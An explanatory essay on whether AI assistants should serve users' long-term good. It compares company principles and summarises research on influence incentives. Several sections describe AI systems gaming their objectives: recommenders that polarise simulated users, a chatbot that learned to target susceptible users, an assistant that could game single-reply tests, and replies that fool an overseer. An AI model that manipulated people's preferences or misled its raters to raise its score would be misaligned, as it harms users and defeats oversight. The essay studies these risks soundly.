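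Anthropic prefers to explain its reasons and rely on the model's judgement where it can. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule always to recommend professional help when someone discusses emotional topics. A model that learned to follow this rule even when doing so didn't help the person might generalise, and come to care more about protecting itself from blame than about the people it talks to.

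### What the companies say they want

Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider a user's immediate request, her deeper goals, her unstated preferences, her right to decide about her own life, and her well-being. Considering her well-being includes "giving appropriate weight to the long-term flourishing of the user". They accept forms of reliance "that a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but it's different if she has said she wants to improve. By this standard Claude can simply write the letter to the landlord, but should hesitate to write the German essay if it knows about the evening class. They want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it is good for them and not out of compulsion.

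OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it last rewrote on 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists its five values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under the new text, models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. According to the blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, they should also check with a user who might not endorse her own request on reflection.

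Both companies appeal to what people would want on reflection, but they differ on whether the model should have aims of its own. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that it doesn't want models to pursue that goal independently. It wants them to follow a "chain of command" that ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, because otherwise OpenAI would be deciding moral questions for everyone. Anthropic wants Claude to help people because Claude cares about them. Zvi thinks the October rewrite widened this gap, since OpenAI's document still consists mainly of rules for action while Anthropic's emphasises character.

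The gap may matter less in an ordinary conversation. OpenAI expects the model to write a business plan for a tobacco company if a user asks for one, and counts dwelling on whether the business is ethically justified as a violation. Askell and colleagues also regard moralising as disrespectful. Both assistants could remind the learner about her class, but they shouldn't lecture her on the value of hard work.

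In March 2026, OpenAI described a commitment to optimise replies for "user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". Somebody still has to decide which time is beneficial, because session length doesn't measure that. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said, "Our goal isn't to hold your attention, but to help you use it well," and added that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But OpenAI also treats return visits as evidence that ChatGPT is useful, so a learner who passes her exam and cancels her subscription counts as a success when judged by time spent but a loss when judged by return visits.

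All these documents describe aims, and the companies admit that their models fall short of them. OpenAI tries to write the Spec up to about three months ahead of what its models do. It gives several reasons for the gap: training can lag behind the text, teach something that conflicts with it, miss rare situations, or produce the right answers for the wrong reasons. When it published the October version, eighteen months after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI was still adjusting how much its models flatter people. That day it updated GPT-6 to use less flattering language for people on the free and Go plans, but left the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers unchanged, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

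### A mode for people who want to be challenged

A company's principles have to suit hundreds of millions of people, including many who just want the essay written. Anderson and colleagues propose that every provider offer at least one widely available mode that it trains and evaluates for long-term well-being, and that users decide whether to turn it on. A user would choose a concierge, a collaborator or a coach, and the provider would explain in plain language when each role would challenge her. If the assistant disagreed with her, it would give a brief reason based on her stated goals or on evidence. She could overrule it, change the goal or switch roles at any time.

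The assistant would also watch for patterns across conversations, such as repeated requests for reassurance, lost sleep or a growing reliance on it for everyday decisions. It might first point out the pattern, then challenge her more directly, and suggest outside help only if the stakes were high. Anderson and colleagues want providers to disclose what each mode optimises for, so that outsiders can check whether "coach" mode changes more than the assistant's tone.

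One objection is that companies could do all this with settings and instructions, without changing how they train the model. That would be quicker, and the tutoring version of GPT-4 in the Turkish experiment shows that instructions alone can change what an assistant does for a student. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for approval will keep tending to depart from such instructions. They have argued for their proposal but not tested it, so nobody yet knows how much the training would add.

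It is also unclear who would turn the mode on. Just over half of the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment chose a sycophantic chatbot over a neutral or challenging one. People who choose a coach may be those who would have practised anyway. But most participants in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment voluntarily set limits that took effect the next day. People may be more willing to accept a challenge that starts tomorrow than one that starts now. If so, a company should offer the coach when users don't have an essay due.

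### Tying one's own hands

Setting a limit for tomorrow is a form of self-binding, in which a person restricts her later options to help her keep to a plan despite temptation. A saver, for example, might ask her bank to lock an account until December. Such commitment devices make sense for people with present bias. The phone limits are good evidence that they can work, but most participants couldn't lift a limit immediately, whereas Anderson and colleagues want users to be able to overrule the coach at any time.

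Suppose that drafting the essay, like practising in the earlier example of present bias, costs the learner 5 units of effort and benefits her by 7 later. On reflection, drafting is worth 2 to her. But on Thursday evening, with β (the weight she gives to later benefits) at 0.6, it feels worth 0.6 × 7 − 5 = −0.8, so she would rather have the assistant write the essay, which counts as 0. Now suppose that one Thursday in five she is ill or has worked late, and drafting costs her 12. On those evenings it is better not to draft, because even on reflection drafting is worth 7 − 12 = −5.

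| What the assistant does | Ordinary Thursday | Bad Thursday | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the essay whenever she asks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always refuses, so she drafts it | 2 | −5 | 0.6 |
| Writes it if she accepts a cost of 1 | 2 | −1 | 1.4 |

The penalty of 1 might be a twenty-minute wait. On an ordinary evening she would accept a penalty of at most 0.8 to avoid drafting, so she drafts. On a bad one drafting feels like −7.8, so she waits and gets her essay. A small obstacle does better than a strict refusal because she can still get the essay on a bad evening. If more than about 29% of her Thursdays were bad, the strict refusal would be worse than no commitment.

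The size of the obstacle matters, however. If β were 0.4, drafting would feel like −2.2 on an ordinary evening. She would sit through the wait every week and still have the assistant write the essay, which would leave her worse off than without the device. Someone who underestimates her own weakness can easily choose an obstacle that annoys her without stopping her. The break reminders that OpenAI introduced in August 2025 were probably easy for most people to ignore, because one of the two buttons is "Keep chatting".

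The obstacle an assistant can impose is also limited. If opening a rival assistant is an obstacle of only 0.3, even a flat refusal holds her back by only 0.3, and she won't draft. A teacher who asks to see the draft as well as the essay may bind her more effectively than any setting in the app.

### Monday's request and Thursday's order

On Monday the learner tells her assistant, "Don't write my German essays for me, even if I ask." At eleven on Thursday night, she orders it to write one. What should it do?

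OpenAI's chain of command settles some conflicts of this kind. In an example from *Introducing the Model Spec*, a developer tells the model to act as a maths tutor and give a fourteen- or fifteen-year-old hints but not the solution, and the developer's instruction takes precedence over the student's. But ranking people by authority doesn't help with the learner's two instructions, because both come from the same person.

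The learner could give herself more authority on Monday by becoming an "operator", the constitution's term for whoever builds a product on Claude. Under the constitution, the operator and user may be the same person, and operators can stop users from changing certain behaviour. She could therefore set up a small tutoring app and write the rule into it on Monday, and the rule would then apply to her as a user on Thursday. However, she would still have the password and could use it to change the rule.

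If all she has done is send a message, there is a case for following either instruction. On Monday she foresaw exactly this order and told the assistant how to respond. If the assistant always obeyed the latest instruction, she could not ask for such help. If some philosophers are right that a commitment can create reasons, Monday's request has extra weight. Askell and colleagues also ask Claude to be more cautious about instructions that unlock behaviour than about instructions that restrict it. But their main concern is that someone might falsely claim authority to get dangerous material, and nobody doubts who is asking for the essay.

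On Thursday, however, she knows what sort of day she has had. It is her class and her evening, and one essay won't do her German much harm. In a comparable case in the constitution, a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with. Claude can voice its concerns but should then fix the bug the user's way. The right to override that Anderson and colleagues describe also supports letting her decide.

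The best time to resolve the conflict is Monday, when she asks the assistant to refuse. It can ask her then what should count as an exception and how she should be able to override the rule. She might decide that she must first wait twenty minutes and write three sentences herself. On Thursday the assistant reminds her of this in a line or two, and if she still wants the essay after doing both, the assistant writes it. She can still override the rule, but on terms she chose when she wasn't tired.

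If she set no terms, the assistant should mention what she said on Monday, ask whether she still means it, and do as she says. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a similar example from the October Model Spec. A model helping someone compare job offers may use a priority she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows her the assumption and lets her correct it. An outright refusal is hard to justify over a single essay. It would be easier to justify for someone who had asked for help to stop gambling, because he could lose his rent money in one evening.

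If she overrides the rule five Thursdays in a row, something is wrong with the rule or with her reasons for having it. The assistant could raise this the following Monday and ask whether she wants a longer wait or no rule at all. She may have decided that she doesn't care much about German, which would be a good reason to drop it.

Ordinary ratings would undermine this arrangement. An assistant that makes her wait on Thursday will probably get a thumbs-down, and a company that trains on those ratings will produce a model that gives in sooner. The company could ask her for the rating on Monday instead. Or a grader could check each conversation against the terms she had set, as it checks replies against a constitution, which would make her own commitment part of the objective. Her terms would suit her better than a general principle about learners, though the company would need her permission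 to keep and use the record.

### What tests of replies can show

Developers test mostly for failures. Laukkonen and colleagues list benchmarks for falsehoods, toxic language and social bias, along with one that covers 510 kinds of harmful behaviour. An assistant could pass all of them without ever helping anyone learn.

OpenAI's Model Spec Evals, released in March 2026, come closer to testing the written aims. They use a small number of scenarios to cover as many statements in the Spec as possible. OpenAI reports that its models' compliance has improved over time, and believes that most of the improvement is real, although judging older models by newer rules lowers their scores slightly. The evals measure behaviour, so they are better evidence than the Spec itself. But the same company writes the rules, trains the models and chooses the scenarios. The results also depend on how hard the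 scenarios are. Thursday's order is a difficult case, and Zvi complains that many of the new examples in the October Spec have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

Even an independent test can be too easy to pass if it scores one reply at a time. An assistant could answer every request for an essay with "Would you like to try a draft first?" and then write the whole thing as soon as the user says no. It would get full marks for supporting her growth on a test that scored only first replies. But if she has twenty-six essays to write and says no nine times out of ten, she will draft only two or three of them.

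Anderson and colleagues call for tests that run over many turns and check whether repeated conversations make a user more reliant on the assistant or more convinced of a mistaken belief. They also want to know whether an assistant challenges some groups more than others, and whether its behaviour changes after an update. Such a test could include both the Monday and the Thursday, and would show whether an assistant gives in at the first "no".

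The test would still score the assistant rather than the learner. If the assistant keeps to her terms every week but corrects her drafts badly, it will score well even though her German may hardly improve. Only a later test of her own writing, with a comparison group, could show whether she has benefited. For broader well-being, Anderson and colleagues suggest established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which people would also have to answer long after the conversations.

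## What can go wrong when an AI optimises for a person's long-term good?

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well month after month. It therefore ignores her original request and supports her unhealthy eating. Alice does end up satisfied, though when she made the request she might have been horrified by this outcome.

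The main objection to giving AI systems long-term objectives is that a system can raise a person's future score by making her easier to please, as well as by helping her. A longer horizon gives it more time to change her and benefit from the change. An objective that rewards such changes creates an influence incentive, a reason for the system to change what a person wants or believes. This can happen without any intent to harm, because training strengthens whatever behaviour raised the total score.

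A better measure than satisfaction wouldn't remove the problem. Suppose developers train an assistant on how well the German learner writes unaided after a year. The assistant would have no reason to persuade her that German doesn't matter, but it could still score better by making her care about German too much. Whenever a friend invited her out, it could remind her how far behind the class she was. She would end the year with excellent German but fewer friends, and by then she might think that was worth it.

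### Preferences that a system can change

An ordinary Markov decision process has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), in which a person can be in several "cognitive states", each with its own reward function. A cognitive state, written θ, covers anything that affects how she judges an action, including her beliefs and mood as well as her preferences. The rule for what happens next becomes

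P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

so an action a can change both the outside world s and the person's state θ. Each version of the person also has a view about how the system should treat the other versions.

In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his normal self.

| Bob's state | Value of showing conspiracy theories | Value of doing nothing |
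|---|---|---|
| Normal | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Over three steps, the better policy depends on which Bob does the judging.

| Preferences used to judge | Conspiracy theories every time | Nothing every time |
|---|---|---|
| Those he starts with | −300 | 30 |
| Those he has at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |
| Those he ends with | 300 | 30 |

If the system scores each step by the user's preferences at that step, its best choice depends on how many steps it plans for. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy material scores 0 in total and doing nothing scores 20, so the system leaves him alone. Over three or more steps, turning him into a conspiracy theorist scores higher. If the system uses his final preferences instead, influencing him scores highest even over a single step.

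Changing the normal Bob's −100 to −1,000, to reflect a real dread of becoming a conspiracy theorist, only delays the result, because influence then comes out ahead from the thirteenth step. Carroll and colleagues add that if the normal Bob could exaggerate his objection to protect himself, the other Bob could exaggerate his enthusiasm in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

They also prove a more general result for cases with two sets of preferences and a change that can't be undone. When reward is judged by current preferences, a long enough horizon makes the change worthwhile if the average reward after it is higher than the best average without it. This is because the loss from making the change occurs once, while the gain continues for as long as the objective counts reward.

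Influence isn't always bad, though. In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has energy she does, even for days when she will be tired again. Carroll and colleagues give her the same numbers as Bob. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the recommender to convert Bob, and no formula that uses only those numbers can approve one and reject the other. A developer could add information about why the two cases differ, but collecting everything relevant for every subject a chatbot discusses would be very hard.

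### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences count. They test each one on Bob and Diana, and on Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His assistant could motivate him, but if he became a poet he would hate the life.

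| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Bob and Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at that step | Influences both | Leaves him alone |
| Final | Those the person ends with | Influences both | Pushes him into poetry, then stops at the last step |
| Initial | Those the person starts with | Leaves both alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Leaves both alone | Pushes him into poetry |
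| Constrained real-time | Current ones, but the system may not alter how they develop | Leaves both alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | Current ones, for the next step only | Leaves both alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | All of them, each with a veto | Leaves both alone | Leaves him alone |

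Optimising for real-time or final preferences gives an AI the most direct incentive to influence those preferences. Recommender systems that learn from clicks over a long period resemble the real-time objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues compare RLHF to the final objective, because raters judge a reply after reading it and the model can earn a higher rating by persuading them. A developer who asks the German learner in June how her year went is also using her final preferences, but over a much longer period.

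Optimising for a person's initial preferences can trap them, although it seems safer because the system can't raise its score by changing what the person wants. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when developers learn his preferences, the system will keep showing him conspiracy material and will draw him back in if he recovers. Asking him again every few months may not help, because he will say he wants more. Derek's case shows another weakness, since the best way to satisfy his initial ambition is to turn him into someone who is miserable.

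The natural-shifts objective allows for people changing their minds on their own, but it excludes helping them improve beyond that, which is much of the reason for having a tutor or a therapy chatbot. It also requires a baseline, and nobody knows what a learner would have come to want after a year without an assistant. The constrained objective needs the same baseline and allows no departure from it. A German teacher under that constraint could hardly teach a poem, because it might change her students' interests.

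A myopic objective removes an AI system's ability or incentive to influence a person in some ways, but not all, and it also limits what the system can do. A privileged objective, which serves one chosen version of the person, works well if the designers choose the right version, such as the energetic Diana or the normal Bob. But they would have to choose for every subject that might come up, and serving the chosen version could still lead the person away from it, as with Derek.

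Under ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, the system may change someone only if every version of her that could come about rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one where no alternative would be better for one version of her without being worse for another. This protects every version of the person, but it also lets any single version stop the system. The tired Diana can block the trainer, and a learner who on Thursday nights resents all reminders could block a year of coaching.

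These examples prove that each objective can fail, but not that it would fail often. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. They expect developers will have to choose between systems that rarely do anything a person might object to and systems that rely on someone's judgement about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

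### Recommenders that changed their simulated users

In simulations, AI systems have learned to influence users without being instructed to. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a simulated recommender that offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources, and earns a reward when the user clicks. A strongly left-wing user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Drawing on studies of polarisation, the researchers assumed that articles from the opposing side make users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

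The recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what left-wing users liked. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, before exploiting their stronger taste for left-wing ones. It learned to polarise every type of user except centrists.

A rough calculation shows how a recommender can gain clicks by changing how a user responds to articles. Suppose eight right-wing articles raise a strongly left-wing user's click rate on left-wing articles from 40% to 75%. Showing each right-wing article loses the system 0.3 expected clicks, or 2.4 in total. Fifteen left-wing articles afterwards bring 15 × 0.35 = 5.25 more clicks than they would have. A recommender that optimised only for the next click would never show the right-wing articles.

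Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. They define a system as exploiting it if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations didn't affect users' preferences. They built the polarising effect into the simulation, so the result shows that a learning system can find and use such an effect, but not that real feeds do so.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested a penalty for shifting users' preferences as a remedy. Its simulated users gradually adopt preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy, and users with certain preferences are easier to engage because they choose more predictably. The paper compared myopic and long-horizon recommenders, with and without the penalty. It scored each one by users' current preferences, their initial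 preferences, and the "natural" preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that optimised for long-term engagement got the most engagement by pushing users towards the same preferences. The items they chose from its feed had no value by their original standards. The recommender that optimised only for immediate engagement also shifted users' preferences, but less.

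The penalty largely prevented this, but it reduced engagement by 30%, leaving the long-horizon system with less engagement than the plain myopic one. The researchers describe this loss as slight, though few companies would agree. They also scored the penalised systems on the same measures they had used to train them, so high scores were to be expected. A penalty of this kind would also discourage many real and welcome changes of taste.

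Carroll, Dragan and colleagues also trained a model on records of past choices to forecast how preferences would develop under an undeployed recommender. Its forecasts were too favourable to the unpenalised long-horizon system but still ranked it below the penalised one. A company could in principle use such forecasts to look for unwanted shifts before a launch. But the method depends on an assumption about how people's choices reflect their preferences, and the researchers deliberately chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift preferences.

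A system can also raise its score by changing who its users are. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020) studies systems that alter the population they serve, for example by driving some users away. Suppose half the people learning German with an assistant rate it 9, and the other half, who find the language hard, rate it 5. If the second half give up, the average rating rises from 7 to 9 although nobody has learned any more German.

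Language models can learn related behaviour. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated ratings, and it learned to single out susceptible users, although it exploited a weakness they already had rather than creating one.

### Short horizons as a safety measure

Some safety researchers would therefore rather keep horizons short. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if the behaviour would raise the system's score, revealed if training would teach the behaviour to a capable enough system, and pursued if the system does it. A myopic algorithm can leave an incentive present but unrevealed. In Bob's case, it would record the −100 for the first conspiracy video and never connect that video with the higher scores that followed.

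This approach is attractive because it doesn't depend on the system having good values. Carroll and colleagues point out that if a form of influence takes N steps, a system trained over fewer than N steps can't carry it out during training. Testing a finished system is less reassuring, because a system that manipulates no one may just not be capable of it yet. Krueger and colleagues therefore design "unit tests", environments so simple that a system will pursue any incentive its training reveals.

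Optimising over a longer horizon can discourage clickbait, which wins a click now but makes users distrust the feed later. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But Carroll and colleagues warn that the same change could reward a system for building addictive habits. In one of their artificial examples, the system gains from influencing the user only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a developer can't assume that steadily lengthening or shortening the horizon will make a system safer.

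It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Even if a company trains only on single replies, an A/B test that rewards return visits can favour versions that change people in ways that keep them coming back.

MONA, short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", tries to combine a short horizon with foresight. The system optimises only its next step, and its reward is the approval of an overseer who considers where that step is likely to lead. MONA uses the same mathematics as the one-step rewards described earlier, where an estimate of long-run value lets a system act well without looking ahead. Here the overseer supplies that estimate.

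Suppose an assistant could either ask the German learner for a draft or tell her that nobody needs to write German any more. If developers train it on her satisfaction over the whole year, they reward whichever leads to higher ratings, even if they never notice why it worked. With MONA, the overseer expects the request for a draft to help, so she approves it, and she rejects the discouraging remark. The overseer may miss a subtler remark of the same kind, but the assistant earns nothing extra if that remark makes the learner easier to please in March.

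This makes the overseer's job hard. Ordinary RLHF already trains on approval of single replies, and the GPT-4o update showed that this can go wrong when the approval is short-sighted. A MONA overseer would need to know what helps people months later, and most contractors don't. She would also have to resist persuasion, because a reply that fools her scores as well as one that deserves her approval. Training would also discourage good ideas that she couldn't recognise, such as an odd exercise that would work very well but that she had no reason to expect much from.

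Long trials could give her some of the knowledge she needs. If a six-month trial found that learners write better after correcting their own drafts, she could start to approve replies that ask them to do so. She can ask how the improvement came about before she lets the result affect the system. If the company instead automatically approved whatever had raised satisfaction after six months, without asking how, it would restore both the long horizon and the influence incentive.

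MONA can therefore reconcile the two aims where overseers understand what is good for people and how to bring it about. It is slower than letting a system search for whatever works, and the overseer, or whoever employs her, still has to decide whether the tired or the energetic Diana should prevail.

### Who defines the good?

A company that decides what is good for its users in the long term risks paternalism, or overriding people's choices for their own benefit. Laukkonen and colleagues worry about systems that carry hidden assumptions about how to live and push people towards a narrow set of values while presenting the pressure as kindness. They contrast "consented guidance", where a user authorises a system to help her act on her own higher goals, with "technocratic imposition", where someone else defines or enforces those goals. They accept that some people may choose an assistant that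 just follows instructions, but they don't conclude that assistants should satisfy every passing wish.

Consent helps, but it covers only what a person has agreed to. A learner who asks for a German coach has agreed to corrections and probably to reminders. She may also be glad if she comes to love the language, even though she couldn't have described that beforehand. She hasn't agreed to let the assistant play on her shame or discourage her from seeing friends, however much German she learns as a result. She first consents before the assistant has had a chance to influence her, but if she renews her consent months later, her answer may partly reflect that influence. She could reduce this problem by ruling out certain methods in advance and discussing the renewal with someone else.

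People also disagree about what a good life contains. Laukkonen and colleagues cite research across several countries that found some common patterns, such as the importance of social connection, but also trade-offs that depend on local circumstances. Suppose a woman is choosing between a job in another city and staying near her ageing parents. The job scores 8 for independence and 4 for relationships, and staying scores 5 and 8. If independence has a weight of 0.7 and relationships 0.3, the job has the higher total, 6.8 to 5.9. If the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, staying has the higher total, 6.8 to 5.6. Families and cultures differ on those weights, and an assistant that applied one set to everyone would push millions of people in the same direction.

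Letting each user set her own weights would help with disagreement, but a well-being score would still be a risky target. Besides the usual trouble with Goodhart's law, the system can change the person who supplies the score. If people judge their lives against their expectations, an assistant can raise their scores by lowering those expectations. It might discourage a nurse from applying to medical school, because several exhausting years would reduce her life satisfaction and she might fail. It might also treat a widow's grief as a problem to get rid of as fast as possible, when she may not want that.

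### Influence that nobody chose

Defenders of long-term objectives can fairly reply that short-term objectives change people too. The myopic recommender in the simulation also shifted its users' preferences. Denton and colleagues suggest that people may absorb the outlook built into a system along with its answers, and that this could cause friction when that outlook conflicts with their community's values. An assistant that writes every essay on request may gradually teach a learner that writing is something to delegate, even if nobody at the company intended this.

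Carroll and colleagues make the same point about design, arguing that almost any system people use for long enough will affect what they want, and that leaving those effects out of the model doesn't prevent them. On this view, critics who accuse an assistant with long-term aims of steering people should compare it with the steering that already happens without anyone being asked to consent.

The reply shows that short horizons aren't neutral, but it doesn't show that long ones are safer. A system with a short horizon changes people mostly as a side effect, and some of those changes may be harmless or cancel out. A system that optimises over a year can keep whichever changes raise its score and get better at producing them. If its measure of the good is slightly wrong, it will push people consistently in the wrong direction, and the people it has changed may be the least likely to complain.

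Measuring long-term effects is less dangerous than maximising them. A company could record how its assistant changes what people ask for and how they spend their time, without training the assistant to raise any of these figures. It could then use the results to compare designs or withdraw a bad one. If the company repeatedly selected designs using the same figures, some of the incentive to raise them would return, so somebody would still have to examine how each improvement came about. The company could also show users their own records. If the learner saw in June that she was asking for finished essays twice as often as in September, she could decide whether she minded.
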